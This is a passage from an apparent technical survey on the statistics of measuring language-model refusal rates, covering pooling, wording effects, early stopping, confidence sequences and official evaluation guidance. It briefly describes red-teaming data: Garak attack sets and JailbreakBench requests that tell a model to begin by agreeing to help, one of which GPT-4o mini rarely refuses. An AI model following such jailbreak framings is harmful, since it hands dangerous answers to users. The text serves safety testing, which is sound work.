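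NIST's statistical models also split the total variance into variance between questions and variance within each question. The language models averaged roughly 83% accuracy on two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table puzzles, they answered the same question more consistently than on the fallacy puzzles, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Two models with the same average refusal rate can differ in the same way. If both average 50%, one might always refuse half the prompts and never refuse the rest, while the other might refuse each prompt half the time.

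### Pooling only similar prompts

A tester can pool only similar prompts instead of pooling all prompts to some degree. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings into clusters. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a uniform prior. The overall rate is the average over clusters, so 50 near-copies of one prompt count no more than a single distinctive one. The number of clusters is uncertain, and the method gives more weight to cluster counts that explain the data better.

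They tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for probing the security of language models. Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. Clustering reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with statistical models that ignored the clusters. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent ones.

The intervals from this method look too narrow. On one set of attacks against Pythia, the interval for the average success rate was 64% to 69% with one similarity measure and 70% to 76% with another. These intervals don't overlap even though the responses were the same, so neither fully reflects the uncertainty about how to group the prompts. The method also gives every prompt in a cluster the same estimate, even if the model refuses one wording and answers a very similar one. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest allowing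 rates to vary within clusters as a future extension.

### The cost to an unusual prompt

The main argument for partial pooling is that it reduces the average error across prompts. This reduction is easy to calculate in the beta-binomial model. The table shows the root-mean-square error with 5 samples per prompt and an overall mean refusal rate of 10%.

| Method | κ = 2 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 11.0 points | 13.1 points |
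| Partial pooling | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| Complete pooling | 17.3 | 6.5 |

But a lower average error over 100 prompts may not matter to someone who wants the refusal rate on one of them. At κ = 20, partial pooling has a lower expected error than the observed rate only for prompts whose true rate is between about 2% and 36%. Around 94% of prompts fall in that range, which is why the average error falls. For the others, the expected error is higher, and for a few it is much higher.

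Suppose prompt A has a true refusal rate of 80%. The average of the unpooled estimates would be 80% at any sample size. The pooled ones would be far lower:

| Samples of prompt A | Average pooled estimate, κ = 2 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 24% |
| 20 | 74% | 45% |
| 100 | 79% | 68% |

This matters because the unusual prompt is often the one a safety tester is looking for. Kher and colleagues sampled GPT-4o mini's responses to 100 harmful requests and used a separate beta prior for each, with no pooling. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Pooling the requests with a mean of 95% and a κ of 10 would have given an estimated refusal rate of 63% for a request that the model answered 5 times out of 5. Kher and colleagues mention hierarchical models as future work.

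Fitting the model well gives a lower κ if the test set contains several prompts like these. But with only one exception among hundreds of similar prompts, κ can stay high, which pulls the exception's estimated refusal rate towards the rest.

When a tester selects prompts for their high counts in a small first batch, the estimated rates for those prompts tend to be too high. Pooling can also correct this if the beta distribution describes the prompts' rates well. Drawing new samples for those prompts avoids that assumption.

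### Rates near 0% and 100%

A beta prior with a high concentration also has the wrong shape for refusal rates that cluster near 0% and 100%, because it has a single peak near its mean. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found a similar pattern in groups of AI judges. The number of correct judgments had peaks at both ends of the range, while a binomial distribution with one shared accuracy predicted a single peak.

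This is strong evidence against complete pooling but not against every beta distribution, because the density rises towards both 0 and 1 when κm and κ(1 − m) are both below 1. However, a single beta distribution can't describe several separate groups of prompts. Suppose the model refuses 90% of prompts about 2% of the time and the other 10% about 80% of the time. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has m = 9.8% and κ = 0.61, and it gives an estimate of 37% after 2 refusals in 5 samples. If the two groups are known, the same result implies a 60% chance that the prompt's rate is about 80% and a 40% chance that it is about 2%. The average of these is 49%, but no prompt has a rate near 49% or 37%.

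A mixture of beta distributions can describe such groups. Tironi and colleagues fit mixtures with one to four components and choose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They tested the method on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per question. They estimated averages over all questions, such as the chance that a model answers correctly 60 times in a row. For refusals, the equivalent is the chance that a model refuses a randomly chosen harmful prompt in all 60 attempts.

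With 5 attempts per question on competition mathematics, pooling reduced the typical error for two such measures from 13–15 points, using each question's observed rate, to 5–7. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the error fell from 13.7 points to 1.4. Observed rates do badly here because a question answered correctly 5 times out of 5 counts as one the model never gets wrong. With at least 60 attempts per question, observed rates were more accurate than pooling.

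These results support hierarchical models more than mixtures. The criterion chose a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, and in every fit to the 3,600 questions with 5 attempts each. With at least 35 attempts, 75% of the fits to those questions used two or more components. The number of samples also limits the number of components. A mixture of H components has 3H − 1 parameters, and n samples per prompt can identify at most n of them, so five samples allow at most two components. A mixture is most useful when a tester has many prompts and many samples of each, but pooling is less necessary when each prompt has many samples.

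### Checking the model and adding predictors

A posterior predictive check can reveal a bad fit. The tester simulates datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one, for example by counting how many prompts have each number of refusals from 0 to 5. The table shows the expected counts for 100 prompts in the two-group example.

| Refusals in 5 | Two groups (the truth) | Single beta distribution | One shared rate |
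|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 32.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | under 0.1 |

The check would easily rule out a shared rate, since real data would contain about seven prompts with 4 or 5 refusals and the shared-rate model predicts almost none. The single beta distribution would be harder to rule out, because its predictions differ from the truth by at most about 3 prompts in each row. Passing the check with 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the estimate for an unusual prompt is right.

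Another option is to fit pooled and unpooled models and compare how well they predict data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of people doing laboratory tasks, compared independent and hierarchical models this way and chose a hierarchical one. This comparison again measures average performance, so it can favour a model that is wrong about a few prompts.

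Adding predictors such as the topic or level of risk to the model can reduce the bias, because each prompt's estimate then moves towards the average for similar prompts rather than the average for all prompts. Suppose harmless prompts have a mean refusal rate of 5% and dangerous ones 60%, with a κ of 20 in both groups. After 2 refusals in 5 samples, the estimate is 12% for a harmless prompt and 56% for a dangerous one. The estimate for an unusual prompt is still pulled towards its group's mean.

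Weidener and colleagues used predictors of this kind in a logistic regression, with terms for the type of task, the level of biological risk and whether the model came from Anthropic. They did not fit a random effect for each prompt, because the correlation between responses to the same prompt was only about 0.022. In a beta-binomial model, that correlation would imply a κ of about 44 and very strong pooling. But it was calculated across many models with enormously different average refusal rates, so it doesn't show that prompts are nearly interchangeable for any one model. A tester should estimate κ for the model under test.

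Whichever model testers choose, they should report both the pooled and unpooled estimates, along with x, n, m and κ. Prompt A had 2 refusals in 5 samples, so its unpooled estimate is 40% (11.8% to 76.9%). With m = 10% and κ = 20, its pooled estimate is 16% (4.7% to 32.4%). When the gap is this large, the conclusion depends mostly on other prompts, and it is usually best to draw more samples of prompt A.

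### How much the wording matters

Refusal rates can vary widely across wordings of one request, even though those wordings are a natural group to pool. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in 100 US cities. They used nine wordings and asked each three times per city. With one wording that asked for a list, the model never refused. It refused 64% to 84% of the time when the wording asked for advice about doctors or nursing homes.

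Smaller changes can have a large effect on one model and little effect on another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models for criminal law work, began 200 requests with a sentence saying the user was a lawyer, then tried a paraphrase of similar length and style. Llama refused 11 requests with one version and 12 with the other, while Apertus's refusals rose from 34 to 57 with the paraphrase.

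*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) directly estimates this variation for a different behaviour, giving in to pressure from users. With four wordings of each kind of pressure, the standard deviation between wordings was 0.45 on the log-odds scale, compared with 2.26 between test questions. At a rate of 30%, 0.45 is roughly 9 percentage points. The wordings in these three studies differ in how much they change the request, so none of the figures is a safe default. A tester should estimate the variation from a pilot with several wordings and at least two samples of each.

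Tironi and colleagues' method can estimate the whole distribution of rates across wordings from few responses. They treated each prompt template as one item and observed 300 answers from tables covering 100 templates of a knowledge test. Their estimated distribution differed from the real one by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a standard method that also used only the observed answers. With 1,500 answers, a version of the standard method that added predictors such as embeddings did best, with an average difference of 1.1 points compared with 1.5 for their method.

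### Depth or breadth

A tester who wants the average refusal rate for a kind of request has to choose between more samples per wording and more wordings. Suppose the tester picks J wordings at random and draws n samples of each. The variance of the estimated average is

τ²/J + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²] / (Jn)

where μ is the mean rate over all wordings and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between them. More samples per wording reduce only the last term. The table assumes a mean of 30%, a standard deviation of 15 points and a budget of 200 samples.

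| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error for the request's mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.3 points |
| 2 | 100 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.2 |

With one wording, even a million samples would leave a standard error of 15 percentage points. Spreading the same number of samples over 20 wordings cuts the error by more than two thirds. Using more wordings always reduces the error, but the gains become small after about 20, and a tester who samples each wording only once can't tell which ones the model refuses.

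If writing and checking a new wording takes as long as drawing c samples, the most efficient number of samples per wording is √(κc), where κ is the concentration of the refusal rates across wordings. In this example κ is 8.3, so if a new wording takes as long as 50 samples, it is best to draw about 20 samples of each. If new wordings took no time, one sample of each would be best.

The formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample of those people use. Twenty paraphrases by one language model may be near-copies of each other. If they represent the variation between wordings only as well as 10 independent wordings would, the standard error rises from 4.5 to about 5.6 points. If all the wordings come from one style of writing, their average refusal rate can also differ from the average across the wordings people use, and no formula based on the variation within the sample can detect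 that difference.

The interval also has to reflect the choice of wordings. If 60 of 200 responses are refusals, the Wilson interval is 24.1% to 36.7%, regardless of how the samples are divided among wordings. For 20 wordings with 10 samples each, the tester should instead calculate the refusal rate for each wording, take the standard deviation of those 20 rates and divide it by √20. Multiplying the result by 2.09, the 95% t value for 20 groups, gives a half-width of about 9.5 points in this example, compared with 6.3 for the Wilson interval.

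To estimate the refusal rate on one exact wording, the best plan is to use that wording for all the samples. With 200 samples, the standard error is then 3.2 points at a refusal rate of 30%. If only 10 of the 200 samples use that wording and the rest use others, the typical error is 13.7 points without pooling and about 10 with it. Pooling the 190 samples of other wordings therefore helps no more than 8 extra samples of that wording would.

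## Stopping early and allocating samples adaptively

A tester can save many samples for other prompts by checking the labels as they arrive and stopping once the answer looks clear. But the Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, and they lose their stated coverage if the stopping point depends on the responses.

### How peeking raises the error rate

Suppose a tester wants to claim that a refusal rate is below 1%. Under the fixed plans described earlier, this takes 299 responses without a refusal or 473 with at most one. A tester who plans for 299, sees one refusal and extends the run to 473 gets two chances to make the claim. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false claim is

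0.99²⁹⁹ + 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷² = 5.0% + 2.6% = 7.6%

The second term is the chance that the only refusal in 473 responses falls among the first 299. Further extensions add to the total:

| Tester gives up after | Refusals allowed at that point | Chance of a false claim so far |
|---|---|---|
| 299 samples | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

Each checkpoint would be valid on its own. A tester who never gave up would be certain to make the false claim eventually.

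Repeated looks also raise the error rate when the true refusal rate is middling. If the true rate is 50%, the Wilson interval from 20 samples wrongly excludes it 4.1% of the time. A second look at 40 samples raises the chance of at least one wrong exclusion to 6.7%, and ten equally spaced looks raise it to roughly 19%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls peeking at the data to choose a sample size a well-known form of "p-hacking". It also notes that a sample size fixed in advance can be too small or far larger than necessary.

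### Stopping at a chosen width

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough still affects coverage, although it seems safer because the tester isn't waiting for a particular answer. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a "fundamental flaw" in an earlier method to assume that a fixed-size interval keeps its confidence level under this rule.

For example, a tester might sample until the half-width of the Wilson interval is at most 10 points. A run with no refusals ends after 16 responses, with an interval of 0% to 19.4%. Runs with one, two or three refusals can end after 24, 30 or 34 responses, respectively. If the true rate is 23%, the whole interval falls below 23% in 4.6% of runs, nearly twice the intended 2.5%.

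*Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) describes a simple correction by Frey. For an interval of ±10 points, the tester adds four imaginary refusals and four imaginary compliances when checking the width, and aims for 96.4% confidence instead of 95%. The observed rate ±10 points then has at least 95% coverage. A run takes between 37 and 111 responses, depending on how mixed they are. In the paper's own comparison at ±5 points, a fixed sample size needed up to almost eight times as many samples as the paper's optimal stopping rule for the same worst-case coverage.

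### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why sampling stopped. Suppose one tester decides to draw 20 samples and gets 3 refusals. Another keeps going until the third refusal, which arrives on the 20th response. The probabilities of these results are

1,140 · p³(1 − p)¹⁷ and 171 · p³(1 − p)¹⁷

The constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so under a uniform prior both testers get the same Beta(4, 18) posterior. Their exact 95% confidence intervals differ, at 3.2% to 37.9% for the first tester and 3.2% to 33.1% for the second, because they also depend on results that each plan could have produced but didn't.

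This property, called the stopping rule principle, holds only if the tester fixed the prior in advance, and it doesn't guarantee coverage at a particular true rate. Under a uniform prior, the probability that p is below 1% first reaches 95% after 298 responses without a refusal, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. Each of these points comes one response before the corresponding checkpoint in the table above. A Bayesian who is willing to stop at any of them therefore falsely claims that p is below 1% about 11% of the time when the true rate is exactly 1%.

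If true rates followed the uniform prior, the posterior would still be correct, and at most 5% of all such claims would be false. But this guarantee is an average over the prior, so it gives little protection if many of the prompts have rates just above 1%. Yaacoub and colleagues point out the same limitation in their method, which guarantees coverage only on average.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that every interval contains p. The tester can therefore check the interval after each response and stop for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

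The simplest construction divides the 5% chance of error among all possible looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, allows the nth look an error of

δₙ = 0.05 · 6/(π²n²)

This is 3.0% at the first look and 0.8% at the second, and the infinite series sums to exactly 5%. The half-width at look n is √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ).

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues give a tighter formula. For yes-or-no labels and 95% confidence, its half-width is

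0.85 · √( [ ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(208) ] / n )

| Samples | Fixed-size Wilson interval at 50% | Howard, Ramdas and colleagues | Dividing the error among looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.1 points | 43.1 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| 1,600 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 7.7 |

Being able to stop at any time thus makes the interval about twice as wide, and getting back to the original width takes about four times as many samples. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues also have a more complicated version that keeps the width just within a factor of two.

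*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a confidence sequence to repeated responses to one prompt and stops sampling when the interval lies entirely above or below a tolerated rate. Its formula gives a half-width of 16.9 percentage points at 100 samples. However, the formula's constants are too small for the paper's guarantee, which is meant to hold however many samples are drawn. If the true rate is 50%, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually. The formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues gives wider intervals and is safer.

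All these formulas allow for the variance at a rate of 50%, so they require many more samples than necessary when refusals are rare. The method of mixtures, which dates back to the 1930s and 1940s and which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues also use, works better. To show that p is below 1%, the tester averages the probability of the observed labels over all rates from 0 to 1%, then divides by their probability at exactly 1%. This ratio starts at 1. If the true rate is 1% or more, its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

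The tester can therefore check the ratio after every response and make the claim as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 449 responses if none are refusals, or 683 if one is, compared with 299 and 473 under fixed plans. The tester needs about 50% more samples but no longer has to choose in advance how many refusals to allow.

Some recent methods use confidence sequences and also choose which benchmark questions to run next. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use results from earlier models to choose questions, while *CELEUS* (2026) more often picks questions where a prediction of the score that takes little compute is likely to be wrong. Both methods estimate an average over a benchmark, so they are of little use for a single prompt.

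### How optstop decides when to stop

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced optstop, a free Python package that stops evaluations early. The package, described in *Knowing When to Stop*, tracks a credible interval for each prompt and uses a hierarchical model to track one for each group of prompts. It stops sampling a prompt or group when its 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 points by default in the tests.

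A fallback rule fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops sampling when the slope is close to zero. An interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the slope always approaches zero, even when the interval is still too wide to be useful. AISI's summary, *Optimal stopping*, therefore overstates what a near-zero slope shows by saying that there is nothing more to learn from the data.

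When the estimated rate is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which delays stopping. It makes no such adjustment for rates near 100%, because it was designed to detect rare successes. Testers should therefore score the outcome they expect to be rare, whether refusal or compliance, as 1.

In one simulation with a realised rate of 0.65%, optstop without its extra caution for low estimates stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the extra caution, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%, while the package's default limit is 1%. Because 2.7% is above that limit, the default settings might not have prevented the early stop.

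The main validation covered nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, with about 200 test items and up to 10 responses to each. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%. The average score changed by a mean of 0.6 points out of 100, and by 2.2 at most. None of the nine combinations measured refusals.

Small changes in the score don't show that the intervals have good coverage. In a separate simulation without early stopping, 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that each interval was calculated for the average over the tested items but checked against the average over the whole population of items. Such intervals leave out the variation between items, which would give coverage of about 82% in that simulation.

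### What optstop shows about one prompt

These savings are a poor guide to how many samples a single prompt needs. With a uniform prior, ten identical responses give a 97% interval about 32 points wide, while the target is 5. For single prompts, the package uses a different prior that leans towards the rate observed so far. After ten identical responses, this prior adds about 0.7 imaginary responses of the same kind and 0.5 of the other. The interval is then about 25 points wide, and it would take 58 identical responses to get it below 5.

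The fallback rule doesn't explain the savings either. According to the paper's appendix, none of the nine tests would have triggered it at the default settings. Its default window also covers 15 updates, more than the 10 responses available for each item.

The savings came from the group level, where the whole test ended once the average over all items was precise enough. In the shortest run, optstop stopped after 54 responses, one for each of 54 items. Two of the tests with yes-or-no scores stopped after 318 responses to 200 items and 815 responses to 198 items, or about 1.6 and 4.1 responses per item. This is good evidence that a few responses per item can be enough to estimate an average, but they leave the rate on any one item very uncertain.

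The paper also acknowledges that the prior for single prompts isn't a true prior, because it depends on the data. The stopping rule principle therefore doesn't strictly apply to decisions about one prompt.

Some testers use a simpler rule and skip the remaining repetitions once the results look consistent. Inspect's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the institute's evaluation software, lists this as a common use. The rule can bias the observed rate. Suppose a tester stops if the first 5 responses are identical and otherwise continues to 20. If the true refusal rate is 10%, the first 5 responses are all compliances 59% of the time, and the tester records a rate of 0%. Averaged over many such runs, the recorded rate is 5.6% instead of 10%. At a true rate of 90%, it is 94.4%. The rule therefore makes the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging only the first 5 responses from every run would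 avoid this bias.

### Sending samples to the uncertain prompts

Early stopping on one prompt frees samples for others, and Kher and colleagues developed a rule for where to send them. They wanted to know how many prompts in a set have a refusal rate above some threshold. Each prompt has its own beta posterior, which gives a probability γ that its rate is below the threshold. The variance of the number of prompts above the threshold is then

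Σ γ(1 − γ)

A prompt contributes most to this sum when γ is one half and almost nothing when the answer is nearly certain. The greedy version of the rule draws each new response from the prompt where one more response is expected to reduce the sum the most.

They tested the rule on the 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini mentioned earlier, taken from the safety benchmark JailbreakBench. Each request told the model to begin with a sentence agreeing to help. They collected at least 100 responses per prompt at temperature 1, then replayed them in different orders to compare the adaptive rule with equal sampling. The savings are the reduction in responses needed to match the accuracy of equal sampling with 50 responses per prompt.

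The greedy rule saved nothing at a threshold of 95%, and at 90% it never reached and held the required accuracy. It saved 54% at a threshold of 80%, about 70% at thresholds of 70% and 60%, and 84% at a threshold of 50%.

The difference comes from how many samples the ordinary prompts need before sampling can stop. In the stored responses, the model refused 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time. The table shows what we can infer about the refusal rate of one such prompt after a run of refusals, using the experiment's Jeffreys prior.

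| Refusals in a row | Probability that the rate is above 80% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 85% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With a threshold of 80%, ten refusals are nearly enough to decide whether a prompt's refusal rate is above it, so the rule can give the remaining samples to the few prompts with mixed responses. With a threshold of 95%, almost every prompt stays uncertain for dozens of responses, so almost all of them need more samples, which equal sampling already provides.

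The high threshold also made the rule slow to cover all the prompts. After 100 responses, it had sampled only 26 of the 100 prompts, and sampling all of them took 400 responses. Until a prompt was sampled, its estimate came entirely from the prior.

Adaptive sampling needs more care when a tester compares two models, because separate runs can collect many responses to a prompt from one model and few from the other. Kher and colleagues suggest adding the two models' expected reductions for each prompt and sampling both models on the prompt with the largest total. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 responses per model, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal sampling. Running the greedy rule separately on each model raised this to 92%, but the two models then almost never gave the same number of responses to every prompt.

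Counting the prompts above a threshold can also hide the most serious failure. For example, GPT-4o mini very probably refuses the harmful request mentioned earlier less than 2% of the time, so someone who sent it would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt.

If the threshold is 80% and the model answers a prompt five times in a row, the refusal rate is almost certainly below the threshold, so the allocation rule is unlikely to sample that prompt again. But the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate still runs from 0% to 43%. The rule isn't designed to measure such a prompt precisely, so narrowing the interval takes a separate batch of samples.

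## What evaluation guidance recommends and what refusal studies report

Most published advice on statistics for language model evaluations is about averages over many questions, so some of it needs to be adapted for the refusal rate on one prompt. Refusal studies also mostly report averages, often from only a few samples of each prompt.

### Miller's recommendations

Much of the recent literature starts from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic with five recommendations:

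1. Report a standard error with every score, calculated with the central limit theorem.
2. Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage.
3. Reduce the variance by sampling each question several times, or by reading the model's next-token probabilities.
4. Compare two models by their differences on each question rather than by their overall averages.
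5. Use a power analysis to find out how small a difference the test can detect.

Bowyer and colleagues object to the first of these for small samples, where it gives the Wald interval. The other four depend on what the tester wants to estimate.

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. The estimand is the model's average score over that population. With N questions and K samples of each, the variance of the estimate has the same two parts as in the earlier formula for several wordings:

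[ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / N

Here x is the model's true average score on a question, so Var(x) is the between-prompt variance. E(σ²) is the within-prompt variance, averaged over questions.

In Miller's example, each score is 0 or 1, and the questions' true average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. With K samples per question, the variance of the estimate is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one sample. Two samples per question cut it by a third, and four cut it by half. More samples can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

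With one fixed prompt, the variance comes only from sampling the model's responses, not from the choice of questions, so every extra sample reduces the variance of the estimated refusal rate.

| Samples per prompt | Variance of the average over a population of prompts | Variance of the rate on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 44% | 17% |
| 20 | 37% | 5% |
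| 100 | 34% | 1% |

(Both columns are relative to one sample per prompt. The middle column uses Miller's example.)

Repeated sampling probably helps even less for average refusal rates than in Miller's example. In the beta-binomial model, it can reduce the variance of the estimated average by at most κ/(κ + 1), which gives Miller's two thirds when κ is 2. In the earlier example with two groups of prompts, κ was 0.61, so the limit is 38%. A benchmark designer can therefore have good reasons to stop at two or three samples per prompt, but those reasons don't apply to estimating the refusal rate on a single prompt.

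### Clusters, pairs and power

Clustering can greatly increase the standard error of an average. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that its clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Repeated samples of one prompt form a cluster just as questions about one passage do, and the earlier example with 20 wordings had this structure.

For the rate on one prompt, repeated samples are independent if the service generates each one separately. They share the prompt's true refusal rate, which is what the tester wants to estimate.

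Miller also points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for every score, although it is only right when answers are scored 0 or 1, with no partial credit. In Larsen's example of 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, counting each partial answer as half a refusal gives an average score of 0.375. The formula gives a standard error of 10.8 points, while the actual spread of the scores gives 8.0.

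Next-token probabilities eliminate the within-prompt variance when the model's first token is its whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. For refusals, they give only a rough approximation.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the variance of the estimated difference in their scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If the models' true scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no within-prompt variance, the reduction is a third. With a single prompt, the responses can't be meaningfully paired, because the seventh response from one model has no connection with the seventh from the other.

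Miller's power formula still works for one prompt once the between-prompt terms are removed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two refusal rates, each model needs about

K = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

samples. Telling a rate of 15% from one of 30% takes about 118 samples from each model. With 20 from each, and one rate at 15%, the other would have to be about 54%. Miller's own example concerns averages, where detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. In another, a test has only 198 questions, and raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

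### Why not to lower the temperature

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make responses more alike and the estimate more precise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Miller gives two examples with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token.

In one example, the probabilities of a correct answer at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, each probability above one half becomes 1 and each one below it becomes 0. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the other, the probabilities run from one third to 1, and lowering the temperature to 0 also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

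The change in the average is the bigger problem for a single prompt, because a model that refuses fairly often at temperature 1 can comply every time under greedy decoding. Twenty greedy responses would then give an estimated refusal rate of zero.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al., February 2026) fits mixed models and also distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all similar questions.

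Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy usually have the same estimate, the average score, but they need different intervals. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the scores across questions by √N. This is valid for generalised accuracy, because another set of questions would have given a different average. For benchmark accuracy it makes the interval too wide, because the questions are fixed and only the randomness of the responses adds uncertainty.

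The gap can be large for refusals. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts with 10 samples of each, and the model refuses half of the prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. The usual method gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the tester only wants the average refusal rate on those 100 prompts, the correct margin is 1.4 points.

The refusal rate on one prompt is the benchmark accuracy on a one-item benchmark. The binomial intervals in the earlier sections are therefore the right kind, since they include only the randomness of the responses. The same data can't give an interval for the generalised rate, because one prompt can't show how much prompts differ. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Similarly, a tester can be sure that one model refuses a prompt more often than another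 without knowing which refuses that kind of request more often.

### Official guidance on uncertainty

NIST is also preparing broader guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. It released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. There appears to be no final version yet. The NIST centre behind the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports.

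Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's guidance on uncertainty. The draft identifies two sources of variation that add together, the randomness of the responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items, which are the two terms in Miller's formula. It treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also notes that a statistical analysis may leave out other sources of variation, such as prompt format. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing per-item results.

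The Princeton researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because an average can't distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time. Their study used five runs per task, which is enough to show this difference over a large set of tasks but not to measure one task, because five successes in five runs give a Wilson interval from 57% to 100%.

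The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes and offices, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. This guidance, which still links to the AI 800-2 draft, is even less applicable to the one-prompt problem. Its scope excludes refusal testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It discusses refusals only as an obstacle to measuring ability, and says evaluators may rewrite prompts over several runs to reduce them. That doesn't work for measuring a refusal rate, because each rewrite changes the quantity being estimated.

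Some of the advice does apply to estimating the refusal rate on one prompt. The Network recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and weighing statistical power against cost when choosing the numbers of items and trials.

### What RefusalBench reports

RefusalBench (May 2026), a benchmark of biology prompts, is one of the more careful refusal studies. Weidener and colleagues chose their main tests before running the models, published the system prompt word for word, and used Wilson intervals for proportions because many of their rates were near 0% or 100%.

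Their study also shows how much an interval depends on what they treat as random. In their main comparison between companies, the odds of refusal, p/(1 − p), were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval for this odds ratio is 15 to 30 when they cluster the responses by prompt, and 6 to 78 when they cluster by model.

Clustering by prompt treats the prompts as the random sample and the 19 models as fixed. The interval from 15 to 30 therefore describes how much the ratio might change if the same models received new prompts of the same kind. Clustering by model treats the models as a sample from a larger group, so the interval from 6 to 78 supports a claim about Anthropic's models in general. This interval is much wider because the study had 141 prompts but only 19 models, and only four of those models came from Anthropic.

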